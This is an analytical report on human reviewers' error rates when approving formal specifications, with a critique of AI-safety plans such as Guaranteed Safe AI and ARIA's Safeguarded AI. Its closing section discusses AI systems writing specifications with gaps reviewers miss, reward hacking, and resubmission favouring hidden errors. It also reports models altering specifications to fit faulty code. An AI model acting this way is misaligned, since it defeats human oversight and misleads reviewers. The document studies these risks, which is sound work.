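A reviewer with the 2026 rates misses 51 percent of wrong clauses, so the probability that a given clause is wrong and remains after review is 0.1 × 0.51, or 5.1 percent. The chance that no wrong clause remains among 20 is 0.949^20, or 35 percent. Review almost triples the chance of a specification without errors, a larger gain than the 3 points for a single clause suggest, but about two in three specifications still contain an error. With 100 clauses, roughly as many items as each student had in 2012, the chance of no errors after review is half a percent.

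The reviewer would also remove nearly 5 of the 18 clauses that are correct on average, and the chance of keeping all 18 is less than half a percent. Some of the 35 percent of specifications with no errors would therefore be incomplete. If a user needs all 20 clauses and receives 20 that a reviewer has approved, the chance that they are all correct is only 23 percent (0.929^20).

Wrong clauses probably come in groups, which changes these numbers. A test suite that never pushes `null` can produce several false invariants about the same stack, and a model's mistake about one requirement may recur in every clause. The range from 40 to 100 percent for the Eiffel code also suggests that errors are concentrated in some places. At the same base rate, grouping makes an error-free specification more likely. In the extreme case, nine specifications in ten are entirely correct before any review and the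 tenth is entirely wrong. A team would therefore need to know how a tool's errors are distributed before applying the 12 and 35 percent figures.

### Several reviewers

One remedy is to have more people review each item. If each reviewer independently catches 49 percent of the errors, and one objection is enough to reject an item, then five reviewers together miss 0.51^5, or about 3.5 percent, of the errors.

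But each reviewer also rejects 26 percent of the correct items, so all five approve a correct one only 22 percent of the time. If a tool proposed 900 correct invariants, requiring all five approvals would reject about 700 of them. The table compares this rule with a majority vote.

| Rule | Correct items kept | Wrong items caught | Correct, if approved (90% base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 74% | 49% | 93% |
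| Five reviewers, one objection rejects | 22% | 96.5% | 98% |
| Five reviewers, majority decides | 88% | 48% | 94% |

A majority vote is slightly worse at catching errors than one person, because the detection rate is below 50 percent and most people miss the error. But the vote rejects fewer correct invariants, so it suits a team that mainly worries about losing them.

The 96.5 percent figure also assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, but only 10 percent of programmers detected the wrong postcondition for `common`. At least one of five reviewers would catch that error 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5).

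In the survey, the detection rates for the five think-aloud functions were 10, 17.6, 60, 75 and 82.4 percent, an average of 49 percent. Five independent reviewers would together catch these errors 41, 62, 99, nearly 100 and nearly 100 percent of the time. They would miss about 20 percent of the errors on average, compared with 3.5 percent if each reviewer had a 49 percent chance of catching each error. The first reviewer would catch mostly the easier errors, so a second would catch only 32 percent of those that remain.

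Kaufman and Murali did not pick these functions at random, and small samples exaggerate the spread, so errors in general may vary less. For ordinary errors of the same kind, five reviewers would probably catch somewhere between 80 and 96.5 percent. The invariants that more than 80 percent of the students in 2012 misjudged, such as those for StackAr's `top`, are harder to catch. Five such students would catch fewer than 67 percent of them. Crowd workers' votes on EvoSuite's hard cases were limited in the same way.

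When an error misleads nearly everyone, a different kind of check, such as a tool that searches for counterexamples, would help a team more than another reviewer.

### Trying again after a rejection

So far each proposal has had one review, but a programmer or tool whose proposal fails will often submit another version. If every version is wrong and each has an independent 51 percent chance of approval, the probability that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.49^3, or about 88 percent.

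With three tries, a correct proposal passes 98 percent of the time and an incorrect one 88 percent. These rates are so close that approval is weak evidence of correctness. It multiplies the odds by 0.98 / 0.88, or 1.1, which raises a base rate of 90 percent to only 91.

A stricter review delays the approval of a wrong version but does not prevent it. If all five reviewers have to approve, a wrong version passes 3.5 percent of the time. A person would probably give up after a few rejections, but a program can easily keep generating versions, and after 20 wrong versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 50 percent. This calculation again assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. With a single reviewer, a wrong version of the `common` kind would usually pass on the first try, since 90 percent of programmers approve it.

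This can happen without any intent to deceive the reviewer. A tool that rewrites a rejected specification may keep the same error and remove only the feature that the reviewer noticed. The new version would then be harder to catch, and the 88 percent would be too low. But a proposer who learns from the rejection may instead correct the error. The calculation assumes the proposer cannot do this, so it describes the worst case for someone who understands the requirement.

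*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* gives some evidence on which of these happens, although its models received feedback from a verifier and a second language model, not from people. After each attempt, the second model decided whether the specification needed another revision. Across the three models tested, this process raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification from 25 to 29 percent. It helped GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, but GPT-5.5 did best after the first round of repair and then got worse. The researchers think a failed verification can lead a model to change the specification to fit the faulty code. On average, repeated attempts improved the proposals slightly, but they would raise the chance of a wrong one being approved by much more.

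A team can recover some of the lost information by recording rejections. If two reviewers reject an invariant and a third approves it unchanged, the probability that it is correct falls from a base rate of 90 percent to 79 percent. Somebody who sees only the approval would estimate 93 percent. This calculation doesn't apply directly to a revised invariant, because a rejection of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

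### How safe the assumptions are

The least safe assumption is that reviewers judge independently. The data contradict it, because detection rates were 10 percent for one error and 82 percent for another, which means people tend to miss the same errors. The factor of 1.45 for a single approval doesn't depend on this assumption, only on the rates used to calculate it.

Those rates come from volunteers who worked with short functions and a list in which half the items were wrong. Reviewers may be less vigilant when errors are rare, but no experiment with invariants or assertions seems to have tested this by varying the share of wrong items. In the 2012 study, groups whose lists contained fewer wrong invariants did not consistently detect a smaller share of them. This is weak evidence because the groups also had different programs, and every list had far more than one error per hundred invariants.

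A modest drop in vigilance would make approvals worthless if recognition stayed at 73.9 percent, because an approval carries no information once detection falls to 26 percent. A less suspicious reviewer would presumably also reject fewer correct invariants, which would offset part of the loss. With recognition at 90 percent and detection at 25 percent, an approval would raise the chance that an invariant is correct from 90 percent to 91.5 percent.

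Filtering could lower the detection rate for a different reason, since errors that survive an automatic search for counterexamples are probably harder to refute. If a filter raised the base rate to 90 percent and reviewers caught only 20 percent of the remaining errors, an approved item would have an 89 percent chance of being correct, slightly less than before the review. The table of base rates ignores this effect and applies the same 49 percent detection rate throughout. Its row for GPT-5.5 is also doubtful because Kaufman and Murali's participants could assume that the code was right. A reviewer who assumes this about faulty code would tend to approve specifications that match it.

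Deciding whether to review at all requires comparing the harm of accepting a wrong invariant with that of rejecting a correct one, which Bayes' rule does not account for. If the two errors count equally, review looks pointless at a high base rate. In the example with 1,000 invariants, accepting everything unread leads to 100 mistakes, while review leads to 286, made up of 51 wrong invariants accepted and 235 correct ones rejected. Review prevents 49 false acceptances but adds 235 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does at least 4.8 times as much harm as a false rejection, even before counting the reviewer's time. At a base rate of 50 percent, the break-even ratio is about 0.5.

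Staats and colleagues consider false acceptance the more serious error in testing, but they know of no study that measured the harm from either error. False acceptance may well be more than 4.8 times as harmful as false rejection when a specification protects something important, and less than 4.8 times as harmful for an ordinary regression test.

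## Plans in which humans approve specifications proposed by AI

Several research groups want AI systems to write software together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A small program can check the proof, so nobody has to read the software. But somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behaviour. In some of these plans, an AI system also drafts the specification, and a person approves or rejects it. When programmers did a similar task in experiments, they caught about half of the wrong statements.

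### Intent formalization

In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research describes a version of this plan for everyday programming. He writes that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little or no review, and that the code can look right without doing what they meant. He wants language models to turn a developer's request into machine-checkable statements, which the developer would confirm instead of reading the code.

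Lahiri gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one developer might expect [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might expect both 2s to be removed, leaving [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically writes code that returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Lahiri expresses the second intention with two assertions. One requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and the other requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result.

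These assertions settle which of the two interpretations the developer meant, because they exclude 2, which occurs twice in the input, from the result. But they also accept [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], since neither assertion fixes the order or prevents repeated numbers. A developer who approved them as a complete description would have approved a function that can return duplicates.

When the AI proposes tests as the specification, the developer accepts or rejects them one at a time, as in TiCoder, but when it proposes contracts or logical formulas, the developer has to judge general statements. Lahiri says that only the user can decide whether such a statement is correct, so he wants tools to check as much as they can beforehand and to rank statements by how many bugs they would prevent.

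Another option is to write the specification in a *domain-specific language*, a notation for one narrow kind of software, and have a compiler generate the code from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate English standards for network protocols into such a language. 3DGen has produced verified parsers, the programs that read incoming data, for 20 standard formats. An error in the specification becomes an error in the parser.

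Lahiri lists the design of this interaction as an open problem. He says that real projects will need more than approving and rejecting tests, and proposes English explanations of formal properties, suggestions with well-calibrated confidence, and templates. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues have since found that English explanations did not help programmers judge assertions.

Some current tools already have developers review AI-drafted specifications, but in English. With GitHub's Spec Kit, a developer describes a feature, a coding assistant drafts the requirements, and the developer reviews them before the assistant writes the code. Lahiri thinks this makes it easier to trace code back to requirements, but points out that a machine cannot check the requirements. If the developer misses an error in them, no verifier will find a conflict between the requirements and the code.

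### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea from software to AI systems that act in the world. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
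- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

A few hundred lines of code can check the proof, so people don't need to understand it, but they need to trust that code, the world model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are easy to formalise. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of a specification and people audit every part. At level 6, people write comprehensive specifications by hand, and at level 7 the specification covers everything humans might want. They rank world models on a similar scale, where level 3 requires experts to audit the whole model.

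The scale thus ranks comprehensive handwritten specifications above ones that AI systems write and people audit. But it assumes success, so it doesn't reflect how often people make mistakes when they write or audit. The surveys of linear temporal logic (LTL) suggest that writing is no safer than reading, since every group made more errors when writing formulas than when describing them.

Under the group's plan, society would ideally decide the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation, and regulators and other observers could challenge the specification and the assumptions behind it.

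### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI, which started in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a checker that blocks any output without a valid proof.

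In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, argued that general-purpose models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to train specialised ones for the programme. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this training into tools for modelling and proof. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

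His successor, Nora Ammann, published a new version of the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on cybersecurity first. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Because the guarantee is only as good as those specs and assumptions, she says humans must understand and audit them carefully.

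One part of the programme, led by the software company HASH, works on tools that should help people write specifications and explain what they want, and support audits by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In an earlier description from ARIA, people also review sample trajectories, which are examples of what the system would do. Ammann hopes a small team will be able to audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. Another part of the programme studies how to make specifications reflect the preferences of the people they affect.

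None of the 17 entries on Ammann's reading list is an experiment on how well people review specifications, though one of them, *Intent Formalization*, summarises the TiCoder experiment.

### Approving, judging cases and writing

In these plans, people approve or reject general statements that an AI system has drafted, decide whether a particular behaviour is right, or write the requirement themselves. The table matches each activity with the closest experiments.

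| What the person does | Where the plans rely on it | Closest experiments | How close they come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves drafted statements one by one | Contracts in *Intent Formalization*; audited parts in Dalrymple and colleagues; audits in Ammann | Assertions from a language model; Daikon's invariants; robot specifications | Close for single functions; no evidence on whole systems |
| Decides whether a particular behaviour is right | TiCoder's tests; edge cases and sample trajectories in Safeguarded AI | TiCoder; PICK; generated tests | Close for short programs and small formulas |
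| Writes the requirement | Handwritten specifications in Dalrymple and colleagues | Surveys on LTL | Loose, because participants translated sentences that the researchers supplied |

The experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues is the most relevant to approval, because participants judged assertions drafted by a language model, each shown beside a description of the function, as developers would under Lahiri's plan. The robot experiments are more like approving a safety specification, because participants judged a whole specification without any code and had to consider everything it allowed.

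The evidence is more favourable when people judge particular behaviours. TiCoder's users chose the right program about twice as often as people without it, and PICK helped people choose between formulas they might have misread. Where the documentation was poor, though, crowd workers rejected more than a third of the correct assertions in generated tests. A safety auditor looking at an unusual sample trajectory may likewise have no document that settles whether the behaviour is acceptable.

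The LTL surveys tested only the use of notation. Specialists made errors in one-line formulas, but a person who writes a safety requirement must also work out what to require, and no experiment in this report tested that step.

### Why the experiments count against approval

A proof shows that the code meets the specification. It can succeed even if the specification is wrong, and the resulting certificate may make people less likely to look for the error.

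Only 10 percent of programmers rejected the wrong postcondition for the function `common`. The illustrative wrong version given earlier kept repeated items from the first list, which the function should drop. Suppose a developer approves that version and asks an AI agent for code that provably satisfies it, and the agent writes a function that keeps repeats. The function is wrong, but the verifier accepts the proof, and the function passes both examples in the docstring because neither has a repeated value in the first list.

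Kaufman, Murali and colleagues make a large part of this argument. They cite Lahiri's article as one of several proposals that assume developers can evaluate what a model generates, and they call this assumption largely unexamined. Applying the argument to Guaranteed Safe AI and Safeguarded AI is this report's inference. Published critics of those plans have mostly objected that nobody can write the specifications or model the world well enough.

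The harm from a wrong approval depends on where the code comes from. All the incorrect assertions in the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues reject at least one correct output. If somebody has already written correct code, a verifier will fail to prove such an assertion, which will prompt someone to investigate. That protection disappears when an agent writes the code to fit the specification. It also doesn't apply to specifications that are too weak, because correct code satisfies those too. In the 2023 robot experiment, people were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the robot's team to lose.

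One answer is that approval only has to be better than what it replaces. Lahiri's premise is that many developers no longer read the code at all, so even an unreliable check would be an improvement for them. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, makes the related argument that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit its weaknesses.

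This is a good argument for adding specifications to a process that otherwise has no checks, but a weaker one for replacing close supervision with approval of specifications. Ammann wants AI to operate in areas where a human now has to oversee every step. Ending that oversight would remove a supervisor's chances to notice that the system is doing the wrong thing. None of the experiments compared reviewing a specification with reviewing the code or supervising the system, so nobody knows which catches more errors.

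### Trained reviewers with time and tools

Reviewers approving the specification of a power grid in a programme such as ARIA's would be specialists with purpose-built tools and far more than two minutes for each statement. The students in 2012 worked on paper at less than half a minute per invariant, so their results may be weak evidence of how well such specialists would judge specifications.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. Expertise was the best predictor of accuracy in the experiments on Z. A checker that flagged suspicious annotations helped programmers remove nearly all the wrong ones. Programmers also answered a tool's short questions about code correctly about 90 percent of the time.

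Ammann also points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It used formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), in real systems, including a manned helicopter. They withstood sustained attack by a red team, a group that tests a system by trying to break it. This is good evidence that specialists can write specifications that keep attackers out, but weaker evidence about approving specifications that somebody else has drafted quickly. Specialists can also fail to account for some attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

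Other results suggest that expertise doesn't remove the problem. Researchers who had used or studied LTL still got 28 percent of formulas wrong when they wrote them. Lahiri gives an example of expert reviewers missing an omission. They had labelled this specification, which GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the common elements of two arrays, as "strong":

```
assert all(item in a and item in b for item in result)
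assert len(set(result)) == len(result)
```

In the first line of GPT-4's version, being in the result implies being in both arrays. The second line requires that the result contain no repeats. A correct function satisfies both lines, but so does one that always returns an empty list. Changing "implies" to "exactly when" repairs the specification, because it then also requires every shared element to be in the result.

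An automatic check exposed the omission. Across the evaluation, such checks found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that contained inconsistencies from copying and pasting. Lahiri does not say how many the reviewers labelled correctly, so these five mistakes don't give an error rate, but they show that people who know the notation can overlook a missing case in two lines.

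No experiment has tested professional verification engineers who had days to review a specification and could run whatever tools they wanted. The reply assumes these conditions, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

### Specifications that are shorter than the code

A specification can be much shorter than the program, so the reviewer has less to read. Endres, Kaufman, Murali and Brun (2026) write that Endres and colleagues proposed generated assertions partly for this reason. Lahiri adds that a single well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, which makes review manageable.

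Fewer statements do help, because each one is a chance for error. In the earlier calculation, about one review in 200 left no wrong clauses among 100. With five clauses, 77 percent of reviews would leave none.

But this assumes that short, powerful statements are as easy to judge as the ones they replace, which is doubtful. The assertions that programmers misjudged in 2026 were already short. To accept a class invariant, a reviewer has to consider every method that can change the object, as the `topOfStack` example showed. The shorter statement covers more behaviour, all of which the reviewer has to think about. People judged short statements best when the evidence was short too, as with the `chroot` question, which programmers could answer from three lines of code.

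### Many reviewers over many years

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers can reuse a good safety specification. Once people have found satisfactory ones, verifying a new AI system against them should take much less work than testing the system from scratch. Regulators and other outsiders can also inspect a published specification, so a widely used one would receive far more scrutiny than one person could give it, and people might find errors as they use it.

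This is plausible, but no experiment has tested anything like it. The calculations for several reviewers support part of it, since five people catch many more ordinary errors than one. Extra reviewers help much less with an error that misleads almost everybody, such as the mistake about "red is on exactly once", which got into a published robotics paper.

The reply also works only for specifications that last. It fits a network protocol or the rules for a DNA synthesiser better than the contracts a coding assistant drafts for a single feature, which one developer may read once. Lahiri notes that most software development consists of changing existing code, so specifications will need to change too, and every change needs a new review.

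### Testing the specification

People can also test a specification before they rely on it. Lahiri describes two measures that need only a set of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is *sound* on those tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure *completeness*, a program changes each output and calculates the share of changed outputs that the specification rejects.

The example uses the input lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], which share the elements [2, 3]. The table shows four invented changes applied to both the specification that the experts labelled "strong" and the repaired version.

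| Changed output | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |

The original specification rejects two of the four incorrect outputs, for a completeness of 50 percent, and the repaired version rejects all four. Both accept the correct output. A reviewer who sees that the original allows an empty result can tell that it is flawed without noticing that its first line works in only one direction.

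This reply has the best experimental support of all. It has people judge particular cases instead of all cases at once, which is also how TiCoder and PICK helped people. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications and generate cases where two candidates differ. Ammann's plan to show auditors counterexamples and edge cases has the same rationale.

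Its weakness is that the tests have to include the case that matters, with the right answer. Someone has to supply that answer, and people may disagree on hard cases. Lahiri adds that the changed outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make, and that current methods struggle to run some specifications in rich logics on concrete examples. In the robot experiments, people who drew their own example paths were not measurably more accurate, so reviewers probably can't be relied on to find the revealing cases themselves.

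### Specifications about the physical world

The programmers in the experiments judged statements about short functions whose code fully determined their behaviour. A safety specification for an AI system that acts in the world is harder to judge, for reasons Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, an effect called Goodhart's law.

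Critics doubt that anyone can write such specifications. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees. One commenter on the essay accepts that a proof can show that a program does what its author wants, but asks how anyone would specify that the program never harms something else, for example by sending a series of innocent requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server.

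Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that specifying which DNA is dangerous would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he had never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. In his proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. A reviewer could plausibly get this much simpler specification right, but the board would still have to make the hard judgement of which sequences are safe. The 2024 paper also includes a more ambitious example, in which an AI system verifies that the risk from a given sequence stays below a bound.

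Ammann responds to doubts about the world model by arguing that it doesn't have to be exact. For example, the model might contain only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that claim is true, a guarantee derived from it is valid, even though the model doesn't predict the temperature. Such a bound is much like an invariant, since it has to hold at all times. An auditor deciding whether to approve it has the same problem as a programmer judging one of Daikon's invariants, but has no code to reason from. Nobody has measured how well experts judge such bounds, so this comparison is an inference.

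Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. This is one reason to authorise an AI system for a limited time and then verify it again, as they suggest.

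They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the world model. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. He attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper, but he does not believe the paper's core claims and calls the approach "vaporware". Another commenter thought that label was unfair because the paper was less than a year old. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and says it does not solve every risk from AI.

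Monitoring would not help much with a wrongly approved specification, because it detects when the world behaves differently from the model. If the model is accurate and the specification permits something harmful, every observation will match the model while the harm occurs.

These difficulties matter less for the programme's current work than for its original ambitions. A firewall is software, and experts can state much of what it should do without a theory of harm. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but does not consider it an AI safety plan. Some physical systems are also easier to specify as a whole than in parts. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can formalise safety for a self-driving car, but not what it means for its camera software to recognise objects correctly.

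### Proposers that make errors people miss

How often reviewers catch mistakes depends on the kinds of mistakes they see, and a more capable AI system will make different kinds. It should make fewer, but the remaining mistakes would be those that neither the system nor its automatic checks had caught, and people may find these harder to notice too.

A rough example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a better model raises the share of correct proposals from 90 to 99 percent, while reviewers catch only a tenth of the remaining errors. About 99 percent of approved statements would then be correct, up from 93 percent, but the gain would come from the model, and human approval would add almost nothing.

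The sources do not directly argue that an AI could write specifications with errors its reviewers would tend to miss. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system with strong planning abilities may exploit any gap between a specification and what people intended, but they have in mind a system that acts under the specification. If the same system also wrote the specification, it could leave such a gap where reviewers would not look, even without intending to. If a company trained a model on whether people approved its specifications, the training would reward every error that reviewers missed. Letting a system keep resubmitting rejected drafts would also favor those errors, without any training.

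In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple says that a proof checker's feedback is hard for an AI system to *reward hack* (score well on without doing the task) because a proof has to cover all cases. This is true of proofs, but a human can approve a specification without considering every case, so the advantage doesn't extend to that step.

There is little evidence about whether stronger models already produce errors that are harder to see. GPT-5.5's specifications were more complex and harder to classify than those of weaker models, but a smaller share of them copied the behaviour of faulty code. No one has run an experiment in which people try to find the errors in them.

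Dalrymple and colleagues propose having a second AI system look for errors in the first one's specifications. This would work best if the two made different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may well make the same ones. Ammann writes that the programme aims to use AI agents without trusting them blindly, but that how much it can gain from them still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
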